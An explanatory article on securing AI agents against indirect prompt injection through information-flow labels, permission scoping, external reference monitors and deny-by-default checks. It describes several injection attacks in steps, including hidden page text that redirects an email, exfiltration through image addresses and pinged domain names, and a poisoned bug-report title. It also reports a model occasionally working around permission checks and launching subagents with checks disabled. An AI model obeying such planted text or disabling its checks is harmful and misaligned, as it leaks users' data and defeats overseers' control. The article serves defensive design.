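# Taint Propagation, Capability Scoping, Trust-Boundary Enforcement and Fail-Closed Denial in AI Agent Security

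## Agents that act, and the four requirements

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Like a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can mislead its user, but it can also send mail, pay bills, edit files and run commands. It often chooses these actions just after reading text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming email and shared documents. Anyone who can put text in front of the model therefore has some chance of influencing what the agent does next.

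Developers have responded partly by training models to resist such text and partly by building restrictions into the software around the model. Four requirements recur in the second approach. *Taint propagation* records where data came from. *Capability scoping* limits what the agent may do. ("Capability" here has its older computer-security meaning of permission to do a specific thing to a specific resource, and does not refer to the model's ability.) *Trust-boundary enforcement* checks each action at a point the model cannot alter. *Fail-closed denial* refuses any action that the check does not clearly permit.

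### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. To let one act, a developer describes a set of functions, called tools, and sends the descriptions along with the prompt. The model can then answer in prose or produce a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Two guides for developers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe essentially the same cycle:

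1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, for instance `send_email` with a recipient and a body.
3. The application reads the name and arguments out of the call and runs the matching function.
4. The application adds the function's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model returns either another tool call, which takes the application back to step 3, or a final answer.

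Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." When an agent sends an email, a few lines of conventional code contact the mail server, and the developer could have written those lines to do something else with the model's request or to ignore it. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) turn this into a design rule for coding agents: "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority."

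Developers cannot always run their own check before a tool call executes. For some tools, including web search and page fetching, Anthropic's own servers execute the call, and the developer's application usually sees it only afterwards.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the loop a compact formal model. A component called the *planner* looks at the latest message and picks one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. A tool *f* takes the current state of the outside world, *d* (mailboxes, files, accounts), together with some arguments, and returns a new state and a result:

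*f* : (*d*, arguments) → (*d′*, result)

The result goes back to the model. The change from *d* to *d′* is the *side effect*, such as a sent email or an altered file, and it persists after the conversation ends. The simplest planner that Costa and colleagues describe makes every tool call the model requests, without checking any condition first.

Tools that only read can still have side effects, so *d′* can differ from *d*. For example, fetching a web page reveals the requested address to the page's owner, and an address can carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS that used this method. Text in an untrusted document or website added instructions to the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server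 by loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's data.

### One web page, two emails

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager. The agent has two tools, `fetch_page(url)` and `send_email(to, body)`. If all goes well, the model requests the page and the application fetches it. The model then writes a summary and requests an email to the manager, and the application sends it.

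Now suppose the page's owner has added a line in white type on a white background: anyone summarising this article must send the summary to the review desk, at an address which the line supplies. The user never sees it. The model receives it anyway, because the application pasted the page's whole text into the conversation. If the model goes along with the line, its tool call changes in one place:

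| | Legitimate call | Hijacked call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| `to` | `manager@company.example` | `review@press-desk.example` |
| `body` | "The article argues that..." | "The article argues that..." |

Both calls are well formed and invoke a tool the agent is authorized to use, and their bodies can match word for word. Only the recipient differs, and the call contains nothing to show whether the user chose it, with the words "my manager", or the stranger who wrote the page did.

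Planting instructions in content an agent reads, in order to steer its actions, is called *indirect prompt injection*. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and against code-completion engines. The paper traced the attack to a blurred boundary between data and instructions. In the agent loop, each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the application flattens all the messages into a single string before the model reads them, so the user's request and the page's hidden line arrive together.

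This attack is mild because the page was already public. Costa and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which a user asks for a summary of her recent emails to be sent to her manager, and one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox to an outsider. Real attackers also use hidden instructions. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants followed in October, found by the security company Barracuda and described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

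The wording of the planted text has a large effect on how often a model attempts a forbidden action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a benchmark that compared a crude demand for such an action with a version presenting it as something the user's task required, much as the "review desk" line does. The model glm-4.7 attempted the forbidden call in 28% of trials with the crude wording and in every trial with the task-shaped wording. For gemma-3-12b-it, the rate rose from zero to 57%. But for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model tested in Spanish, it fell from 24% to 4%. These figures count attempts, since the test harness prevented any real harm.

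### Three principles from 1975

The problem of running a program that one does not fully trust is much older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and three of them underlie most of the work on agents:

- **Least privilege.** Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires.
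- **Complete mediation.** The system must check every access to every object for authority.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** The default is no access, and the system grants access only where it finds a permission.

Their argument for fail-safe defaults is that people notice wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful permissions. If a developer gives the email agent a list of approved recipients but forgets the manager, the agent refuses a legitimate email, the user complains, and someone soon fixes the list. If the developer lists banned recipients instead, she will surely leave out the attacker's address, and the agent will send the attacker the email without anything looking wrong.

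In describing complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed since. For an agent, a user's approval of one email is weak evidence that the user would approve a different email an hour later.

None of the three principles covers what happens to data after a program has legitimately obtained it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated that problem separately, as "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser but does not want them passed on to a mailing-list firm. One of the few systems they knew of that attempted this was ADEPT, which tracked the classification of every input to a file and labeled the output with the highest one. Taint propagation descends from that idea.

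Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Least privilege is especially hard to apply to agents because developers don't know an agent's job in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent learns its job from a user's prompt at run time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the agent may then choose among several plans that need different permissions.

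### Four questions about one email

Each of the four requirements answers its own question about a proposed tool call.

| Requirement | Question | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taint propagation | Where did this value come from? | Did the address in `to` originate with the user or with the page? |
| Capability scoping | What may this agent do? | May it email anyone at all, or only the manager? |
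| Trust-boundary enforcement | Where does the check happen? | In code between the model and the mail server, or in a sentence asking the model to be careful? |
| Fail-closed denial | What happens when there is no clear yes? | The staff directory is down and nothing can confirm the manager's address. Does the email wait or go? |

*Taint* is a mark on data recording that an untrusted source produced or influenced it. Tainted data can still be useful. The page should influence the body of the email, since the user asked for a summary of it, but not the choice of recipient. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) states the general rule that text extracted from a document should not have the same authority to choose a destination as a user's explicit request. Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between information that informs a decision and a source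 entitled to approve one. For example, finding the manager's address in a company directory does not amount to approval to send the email.

The four requirements are easy to confuse because, in a well-built agent, more than one of them would stop the hijacked email. Removing them one at a time shows how they differ.

An agent with full access to a user's mail account could track taint perfectly and still send an email it shouldn't. It labels the page, the summary and the review-desk address as untrusted, but the email goes out because nothing checks the labels. Costa and colleagues measured something close to this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. Their planner, FIDES, tracks labels and hides untrusted text from the model by default. With its policy checks off, 21 injections succeeded because nothing prevented the planner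 from opening the hidden text and continuing. Turning the checks on reduced successful injections to zero, both for FIDES and for a basic planner that had allowed 152 without them.

A taint check would still leave this agent with too much permission. Suppose the page is harmless, but the model misreads "my manager" as the whole management mailing list. Every value in the call comes from the user or a trusted directory, so the call passes the taint check. Only a narrower grant, one that covers email to a single person, stops the mistake.

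In the reverse case, the agent may email only the manager, but it does not track data. The page can no longer redirect the summary, but it can still get the agent to paste in a confidential file that the manager has no right to read. A permission only allows or blocks an action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) shows the limits of this with a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control correctly grants the agent the key, but it does not control where the key goes next.

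*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a vulnerability of this kind that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had. Many shell commands that could send data out needed human approval, but `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable, did not. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then ping an address with the keys inside its name, which sent them to the attacker's name server. The paper sorts eleven real attacks by the security principles they broke. All eleven broke secure information flow, and six also broke least privilege. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement, since the paper's discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack also identifies excess privilege as a cause, but its tally does not. Counting that attack as a seventh still leaves four for which the paper lists a failure of information flow but not overly broad permissions.

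Good labels and narrow permissions do nothing unless some code applies them to each call. Mellafe Zuvic audited three widely used toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can request, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised before running it. In a test with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's standard code accepted a request to redirect payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999` because the tool existed and the argument was valid text. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The remedy is a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every call must pass and that the model cannot alter. One checkpoint may not be enough. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not establish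 permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it.

The last requirement concerns what the check does when something goes wrong inside it. Mellafe Zuvic built such a checkpoint, ScopeGate, and an early prototype refused a payment only if the amount was greater than a ceiling. It let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because a "greater than" comparison with NaN is always false. The repaired version checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the payment if any error occurs during the check.

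## Why the checks are placed outside the model

A developer could skip writing a checkpoint like ScopeGate and simply tell the model to send email only where the user wants it to go. That takes one sentence, and a well-trained model will usually comply. The argument for writing the checkpoint anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.
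2. A defence that works most of the time will fail against an attacker who can keep trying.
3. Some side effects are irreversible.
4. Therefore permission for side effects must not rest on the model's judgement.

Developers have worked hard to train models to resist planted instructions since Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023, so the first two premises need checking against current figures.

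### One stream of text

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that a model cannot verify who wrote any part of its input. The markers that separate the user's words from a fetched page are also tokens, the word fragments a model processes, so an attacker can type imitations of them into the page. A passage's position gives the model a statistical hint about its origin, but persuasive wording can outweigh that hint.

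They state this as a theorem. If a system identifies instructions using only the content of the text and the model's own computation, an attacker could write some text that the system has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. They sketch a proof in which the attacker writes in the same medium that the model classifies, and so can search for wording that the model misclassifies, whatever boundary it has learned.

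The theorem shows only that the probability is above zero, and it could be as low as one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu don't claim that every deployment will be compromised or that training never helps. Developers can reserve special markers that outside text cannot reproduce, but the model still has to learn how much weight to give them. Training produces a strong tendency to respect the markers but doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so.

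Older systems solved the same problem by tracking the origin of content outside the content itself. An operating system marks which regions of memory may run as programs, and the processor relies on those marks rather than on the bytes. With parameterized queries, a database receives the command and the customer's input through separate channels, so if a customer types a database command into the name field, the database stores it as a name. Similarly, the email agent's application fetched the page, so it can record where the hidden line came from. That information is lost when the application pastes the page into the conversation, but a check outside the model can keep it.

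OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The email agent is mainly concerned with indirect attacks, and the model failed against about one in 35 of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives a failure rate of 0.1% for single attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't rank the models, but they do show that a good current model separates instructions from data nearly all the time. Saying that models "cannot reliably" do this now means that success isn't guaranteed, and how much that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets.

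### What retries do to a small failure rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As an illustration, here is what the formula gives for two low failure rates:

| Attempts | At least one success, *p* = 0.1% | At least one success, *p* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
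| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are nearly immune, and a hundredth try at a nearly immune one adds little. Averaging *P*(*n*) over a mixture of easy and hard cases always gives a lower figure than putting the average *p* into the formula. The table therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps making attempts of the same quality, and understates the risk from one who learns from each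 failure, because *p* then rises as the attempts go on.

An attacker can also retry across victims. Anthropic points out that the sender of a malicious email need not target anyone in particular and can send the same text to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the expected number of compromised agents is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the attacker will probably compromise zero, one or two agents. If all the agents run the same model in the same setup, their outcomes may be strongly correlated, so that most malicious emails fail on every agent and a rare one works on all of them.

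On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% on one attempt to 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These attacks came from a fixed collection, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed attacks do.

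Anthropic's card reports a test in which Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against several Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and then repeated the test with a stronger attacker. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. "Probes" are an additional safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

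| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 would look fairly safe from the first column alone. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

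Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, which is partly fair. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers seldom know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. The Fable 5.1 row also calls for caution because it includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a classifier sends requests that look like hacking. Every successful attack without probes occurred on requests sent to Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is evidence that newer models are more resistant to attack, although the classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 received, and they may have been easier. The distinction matters little to users, because their agents act on whichever model's answer comes back.

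Newer models also do not always resist injections better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injections less effectively than before, and noted similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A developer who relies on the model's resistance therefore has to retest it with every upgrade.

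### Irreversible actions, and what follows

Even an occasional successful attack can do harm that people can't reverse. The Gray Swan benchmark focuses on such harms: leaked private data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. AgentWiki describes a real attack involving Cline, an AI coding tool, in which an attacker put instructions in the title of a bug report that an AI agent read while sorting reports. The attack led to the theft of the credentials for publishing Cline's software and the release of a malicious version. Withdrawing such a release can't undo what it did on machines that had already run it.

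Many side effects are reversible. If an agent edits files in a folder that keeps every earlier version, its owner can restore the old text, so a developer might reasonably leave such edits to the model. The email agent could likewise save drafts freely and need permission only to send them. Developers need to choose these exceptions carefully, because a reversible step can prepare an irreversible one. An entry in ChatGPT's memory is easy to delete, for example, but the macOS attack used one to leak every later conversation.

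So the premises support a slightly narrower conclusion than the one in the list: something other than the model's judgement must decide whether to allow actions that are hard to reverse or that lead to such actions. In one design, described by Bhattarai and Vu, the model proposes an action from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks the action, its arguments and the context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data, and returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", other trusted code carries out the action.

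They prove that no output from the model can cause a denied action, provided that the checking code is correct and every call passes through it. This is close to true by definition, but it is useful in practice because it changes what an attacker has to look for. An attacker can always try another wording to persuade a model, but no wording gets past a rule that allows email only to the manager. A request to write to the review desk is refused however many times it is made. The attacker has to find a mistake in the rule or in the code instead. Such mistakes exist, and attackers can exploit them every time until someone repairs them, as ScopeGate's early trouble with NaN showed.

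Placing the checks outside the model also matters because the model may bypass them even when no attacker is involved. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched subordinate agents with the checks switched off. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs involved such behaviour, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, but a check that the model can switch off still depends on the model's judgement.

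### The lethal trifecta

Some agents need outside checks more urgently than others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a widely used test, with three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker may have written;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

An agent that can read an attacker's instructions, access private data and send data out can steal that data for the attacker. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of theft. The email agent starts with two, since it reads web pages and sends mail. If the user also lets it search her mailbox, it has all three, and an attacker could use a line on a web page to request her latest contract as easily as the summary.

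The test is useful because a developer can apply it without knowing anything about the model. Researchers at Meta turned it into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". According to AgentWiki's summary, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session, and an agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously.

Willison's trifecta is about data theft, but an agent can also do damage without stealing data. The hijacked email in the running example involves no private data, because the page was public. Similarly, an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files could be tricked into deleting them, even if it has no access to secrets. Bhattarai and Vu widen the third condition to cover any external action, including database changes and memory writes, but they keep private data as a separate condition. A developer who uses the trifecta as a complete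 safety test will therefore miss cases of sabotage and misdirected action.

### Three paths from untrusted text to harm

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, offer a more complete map. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine instructions do what the code prescribes, and an agent is correct, on this view, if its actions faithfully carry out what the user meant. They trace three paths by which untrusted text can break that link:

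- *Attribution confusion.* The agent mistakes an instruction in the data for one from the user. The hidden line about the review desk works this way.
- *Data flow violation.* Data ends up somewhere it should not go, even though the action itself is what the user asked for. In their example, a user wants a debugging report emailed to a teammate, and a planted line in a log file gets secret settings added to the report. The email and its recipient are both correct.
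- *Judgment manipulation.* The text contains no instruction but distorts the agent's conclusions. If the web page describes itself as the work leading experts most admire, the summary may repeat the praise, and the manager may believe it.

Each path has a matching requirement. *Instruction integrity* means that every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user, or to content the user has chosen to trust, as when she asks the agent to follow a recipe. *Data flow integrity* means that sensitive data carries a mark from the moment the agent reads it, and that the system blocks calls taking marked data to unauthorised destinations. *Judgment integrity* means that manipulation leaves the agent's decision unchanged. If *q* is the user's request, *d* the data, *J* the agent's decision and δ an addition to the data that has no bearing on the right answer, then

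*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

A fourth requirement, *tool integrity*, is that each tool should do exactly what it is advertised to do. This is a current concern for OpenClaw, an agent framework whose users install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an attack campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in its marketplace, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons that found a vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

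They argue that the four requirements suffice together because at every step an agent is reasoning, constructing a call or executing one, and each requirement blocks a way of corrupting one of those operations. They graded eleven existing defences, and none fully met all four requirements. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's sequence of calls from the user's request alone and tracks data from there, did best on the two requirements that concern tool calls, instruction integrity and data flow integrity. They credit it with fully enforcing both, and with nothing on the other two.

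### The case for relying on training

There is good recent evidence for training and classifiers as defenses. In Anthropic's September tests of browser agents, attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the company's strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. The part of the Gray Swan benchmark that covers ordinary tool use is the closest match to the email agent, and there the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited a similar result for the earlier Opus 5, zero successes in 129 scenarios, as a sign that prompt injection in browsers might be close to solved.

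A score of zero doesn't prove that attacks will always fail. If the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks working in up to about 2.7% of those situations. The attacks were also first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had tuned them to the system under test. Scores can also change when the test changes. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 at a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts when the model was new, but 4.8% in the September card, which used nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

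A second advantage of training is that a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions can still read everything and change its plan in response. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker to find weaknesses in the company's models, and presents the resulting robustness as compatible with high capability. Outside checks restrict the agent more and take more work to maintain. Qu and colleagues concede that an agent that plans without seeing untrusted content does badly at tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, and that someone has to write a policy by hand for every new tool. Writing these policies becomes impractical with thousands of third-party tools.

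Rules also can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. A rule can establish that the manager is a permitted recipient, but it can't detect that the summary misreads the article, or that the manager is on holiday and the message is urgent. A capable model might detect both problems. Bhattarai and Vu accept the general point and distinguish *authorization security*, which means preventing actions that nobody permitted, from *overall safety*, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. They claim only authorization security for their design.

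Some of Anthropic's safeguards combine features of model training and fixed external rules. Its "auto mode", for example, adds a classifier that examines each proposed tool call and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier is outside the agent's model, but because it is learned, an attacker can in principle look for a call that it will misjudge. Training and fixed rules fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both. Training reduces how often the model proposes a bad action, and fixed rules limit what happens when it does.

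### What fixed rules do not claim to solve

Judgment manipulation is the largest gap. A rule can compare an email address with a list because the address is a separate, structured value, but the agent has to read the page to summarise it, so no software can isolate the page from that task. The formula for judgment integrity is also of little help to a programmer. It applies only to additions that leave the right answer unchanged, and the checking code would need to know the right answer to recognise them. Qu and colleagues admit that judgment integrity is harder to formalise than the other requirements and defend it as a way of marking a problem that existing defences neglect. Detection software that strips out planted instructions gives partial protection here, and CaMeL does not.

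Checks on tool calls also do not catch malicious tools. If `send_email` secretly copies every message to the tool's author, even a perfect check on the recipient will approve the call, and the copy will still go out. Confining the tool, for instance by blocking network connections it does not need, limits the damage, but the tool can still misuse the connections it needs.

Finally, fixed rules enforce whatever policy people have written, and writing a good one is hard. Bhattarai and Vu call this the objection they take most seriously. They note that no program can decide in general whether an action is safe, and they recommend cautious policies with explicit, recorded exceptions. They set targets of less than 5% wrongful refusals and less than 10% loss of task success, but report no measurements against them. Even a sensible policy can go wrong if the code applying it has bad information.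 For example, code cannot apply the rule "Send only to an address the user chose" without a record of who supplied each address.

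## Taint propagation: how labels follow data through the agent loop

The application records who supplied each value by attaching a label to each piece of data the agent reads and working out a label for everything the agent then produces. It stores labels in a separate field that the model can't edit, so hidden text in a page, such as "this page is trusted", doesn't change the page's label.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning asked how a computer could keep secret data out of unclassified files when the data might pass through several programs on the way. Denning's model gives every object a security class, states which classes may flow into which others, and defines an operation for finding the class of combined data. Recent agent defences use the same three parts.

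### Labels and joins

A label covers two properties. *Integrity* concerns who could have influenced the data, and *confidentiality* concerns who may read it. In the simplest scheme, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for "low") or secret (H, for "high"). The symbol ⊑ puts the values in order:

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Here *a* ⊑ *b* means that information with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. "Trusted" is at the bottom because the order ranks labels by how much they restrict the use of data. An agent may use trusted data for anything it may use untrusted data for, and for other things too.

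When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the *join* of their labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So T ⊔ U = U, and L ⊔ H = H.

Denning justified this definition with small programs. Suppose a program may not copy the number *a* into *c*, but may store *a* + *b* there. Anyone can get round the ban by setting *b* to zero, so the sum has to carry every restriction that *a* carries. The word "least" guards against the opposite mistake. Marking everything "untrusted and secret" would also satisfy the argument about sums, but it would make the labels useless. A set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair is called a *lattice*. (Strictly, a lattice also needs a second operation, which these agents don't use.)

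Two levels of secrecy are too few for most offices. Costa and colleagues therefore also use a richer confidentiality label, the set of people who may read a document. The matching integrity label is the set of people who could have written to it. If an agent makes something new from documents *x* and *y*, then

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

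For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can read and edit a budget, while Bob, Carol and Dan can read and edit a schedule. An agent writes a report that draws on both:

| | May read it | Could have influenced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Ann, Bob, Carol | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| Schedule | Bob, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol, Dan |
| Report | Bob, Carol | Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan |

Ann isn't allowed to read the report because it could reveal the schedule, but she could have influenced the report through the budget. By the same logic as before, removing readers from a label or adding writers to it makes it more restrictive. "Public" is the set of all users.

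A full label is a pair, and the join works on each half separately. A web page might have the label (U, L) and a salary database (T, H). Neither label is more restrictive overall, but their join, (U, H), is the most restrictive label possible. An agent with data from both sources in its conversation has met the first two conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 article for developers, uses this same label to mark when an agent may no longer post in public.

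### The tracking loop, step by step

In their basic version, Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop as follows. The full FIDES planner also hides untrusted text from the model.

1. **A message arrives with a label.** It may come from the user, a tool or the model. The planner adds it to the conversation history and replaces the history's label with the join of the old label and the new one.
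2. **The planner queries the model.** The model receives the whole history, so its answer takes the history's label.
3. **The planner turns the answer into an action.** If the model has requested a tool call, the planner copies the answer's label onto the function and onto each argument.
4. **The loop checks the policy.** The policy is a function that takes the labelled call and returns yes or no. If it returns no, the tool doesn't run.
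5. **The tool runs, and its result gets a label.** For a function with label ℓ_f and arguments with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the result's label is

   ℓ_result = ℓ_data ⊔ ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

   where ℓ_data is the join of the labels on all the stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may have changed gets the same label.
6. **The result goes back to step 1 as a new message.** The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer, which carries a label too.

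Step 2 is the crude one because the model's answer takes the join of all its input labels, even if the model ignored most of the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that nobody can yet reliably compute how labels carry through a language model, so the only safe assumption is that every input influenced the output. Finer methods exist, but they have to estimate which inputs the model relied on.

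Step 5 errs in the same direction because it counts all the data a tool *may* read, even if the tool doesn't read it. In the formal version of step 4, a refusal ends the run. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead had the loop report the refusal to the model so the agent could try something else.

Propagation is only as reliable as the initial labels, which someone has to choose. Microsoft and GitHub added labels to the server through which agents read code repositories. The server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is sensible but will sometimes mislabel data. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, the server will label any instructions hidden in it as trusted.

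Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. They set integrity labels using knowledge of the attacks, which a real developer would lack. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the benchmark could arrive through a source labeled as trusted.

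Missing labels are another problem. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for the company's agent toolkit, and said that it treated unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public. That works for a web tool the developer forgot to label, but the contents of an unlabelled customer database would still enter as public.

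### The two emails, with labels

For the user's summary request and the page with the hidden line, the labels are easy to work out:

| Stage | How the loop finds the label | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | The application sets it | (T, L) |
| The call to `fetch_page`, with its `url` | Copied from the history | (T, L) |
| The page's text | (U, L) for the stored page ⊔ (T, L) for the call | (U, L) |
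| The history after the page arrives | (T, L) ⊔ (U, L) | (U, L) |
| The call to `send_email`, with `to` and `body` | Copied from the history | (U, L) |

If the policy allows only trusted influences to lead to an email, step 4 refuses the last call, and nothing reaches the mail server.

The loop refuses both the email to the manager and the email to the review desk, whether or not the model obeyed the hidden line. Both emails have the label (U, L) because the model read the page before writing either. The loop would refuse the honest email even if the page contained no hidden line, since the label depends on where the text came from, not on its content.

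### Two policies and the gap each one leaves

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give them convenient names.

The **trusted action** rule allows a consequential call only if everything that influenced it was trusted. In symbols, the integrity half of ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must be T.

**Permitted flow.** A call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Formally, the call must satisfy *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of permitted readers.

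*SPA* (2026) traces the first of these to Biba's integrity model and the second to the Bell–LaPadula confidentiality model, which dates from the early 1970s.

Permitted flow doesn't prevent prompt injection itself. The web page is public, so anyone may read a summary of it, including whoever runs the review desk, and the policy allows the hijacked email. The policy also doesn't block a call that deletes files, because that call sends no data out. It does limit the damage, since a hijacked agent still can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

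Trusted action has the opposite gap: data can leak without any attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. If the company treats messages between colleagues as trusted, the agent's reply to Marco passes the trusted-action check, sales figures included. Permitted flow catches the mistake. The reply draws on both emails, so its readers are

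{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and Marco is not among them. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied without asking anyone.

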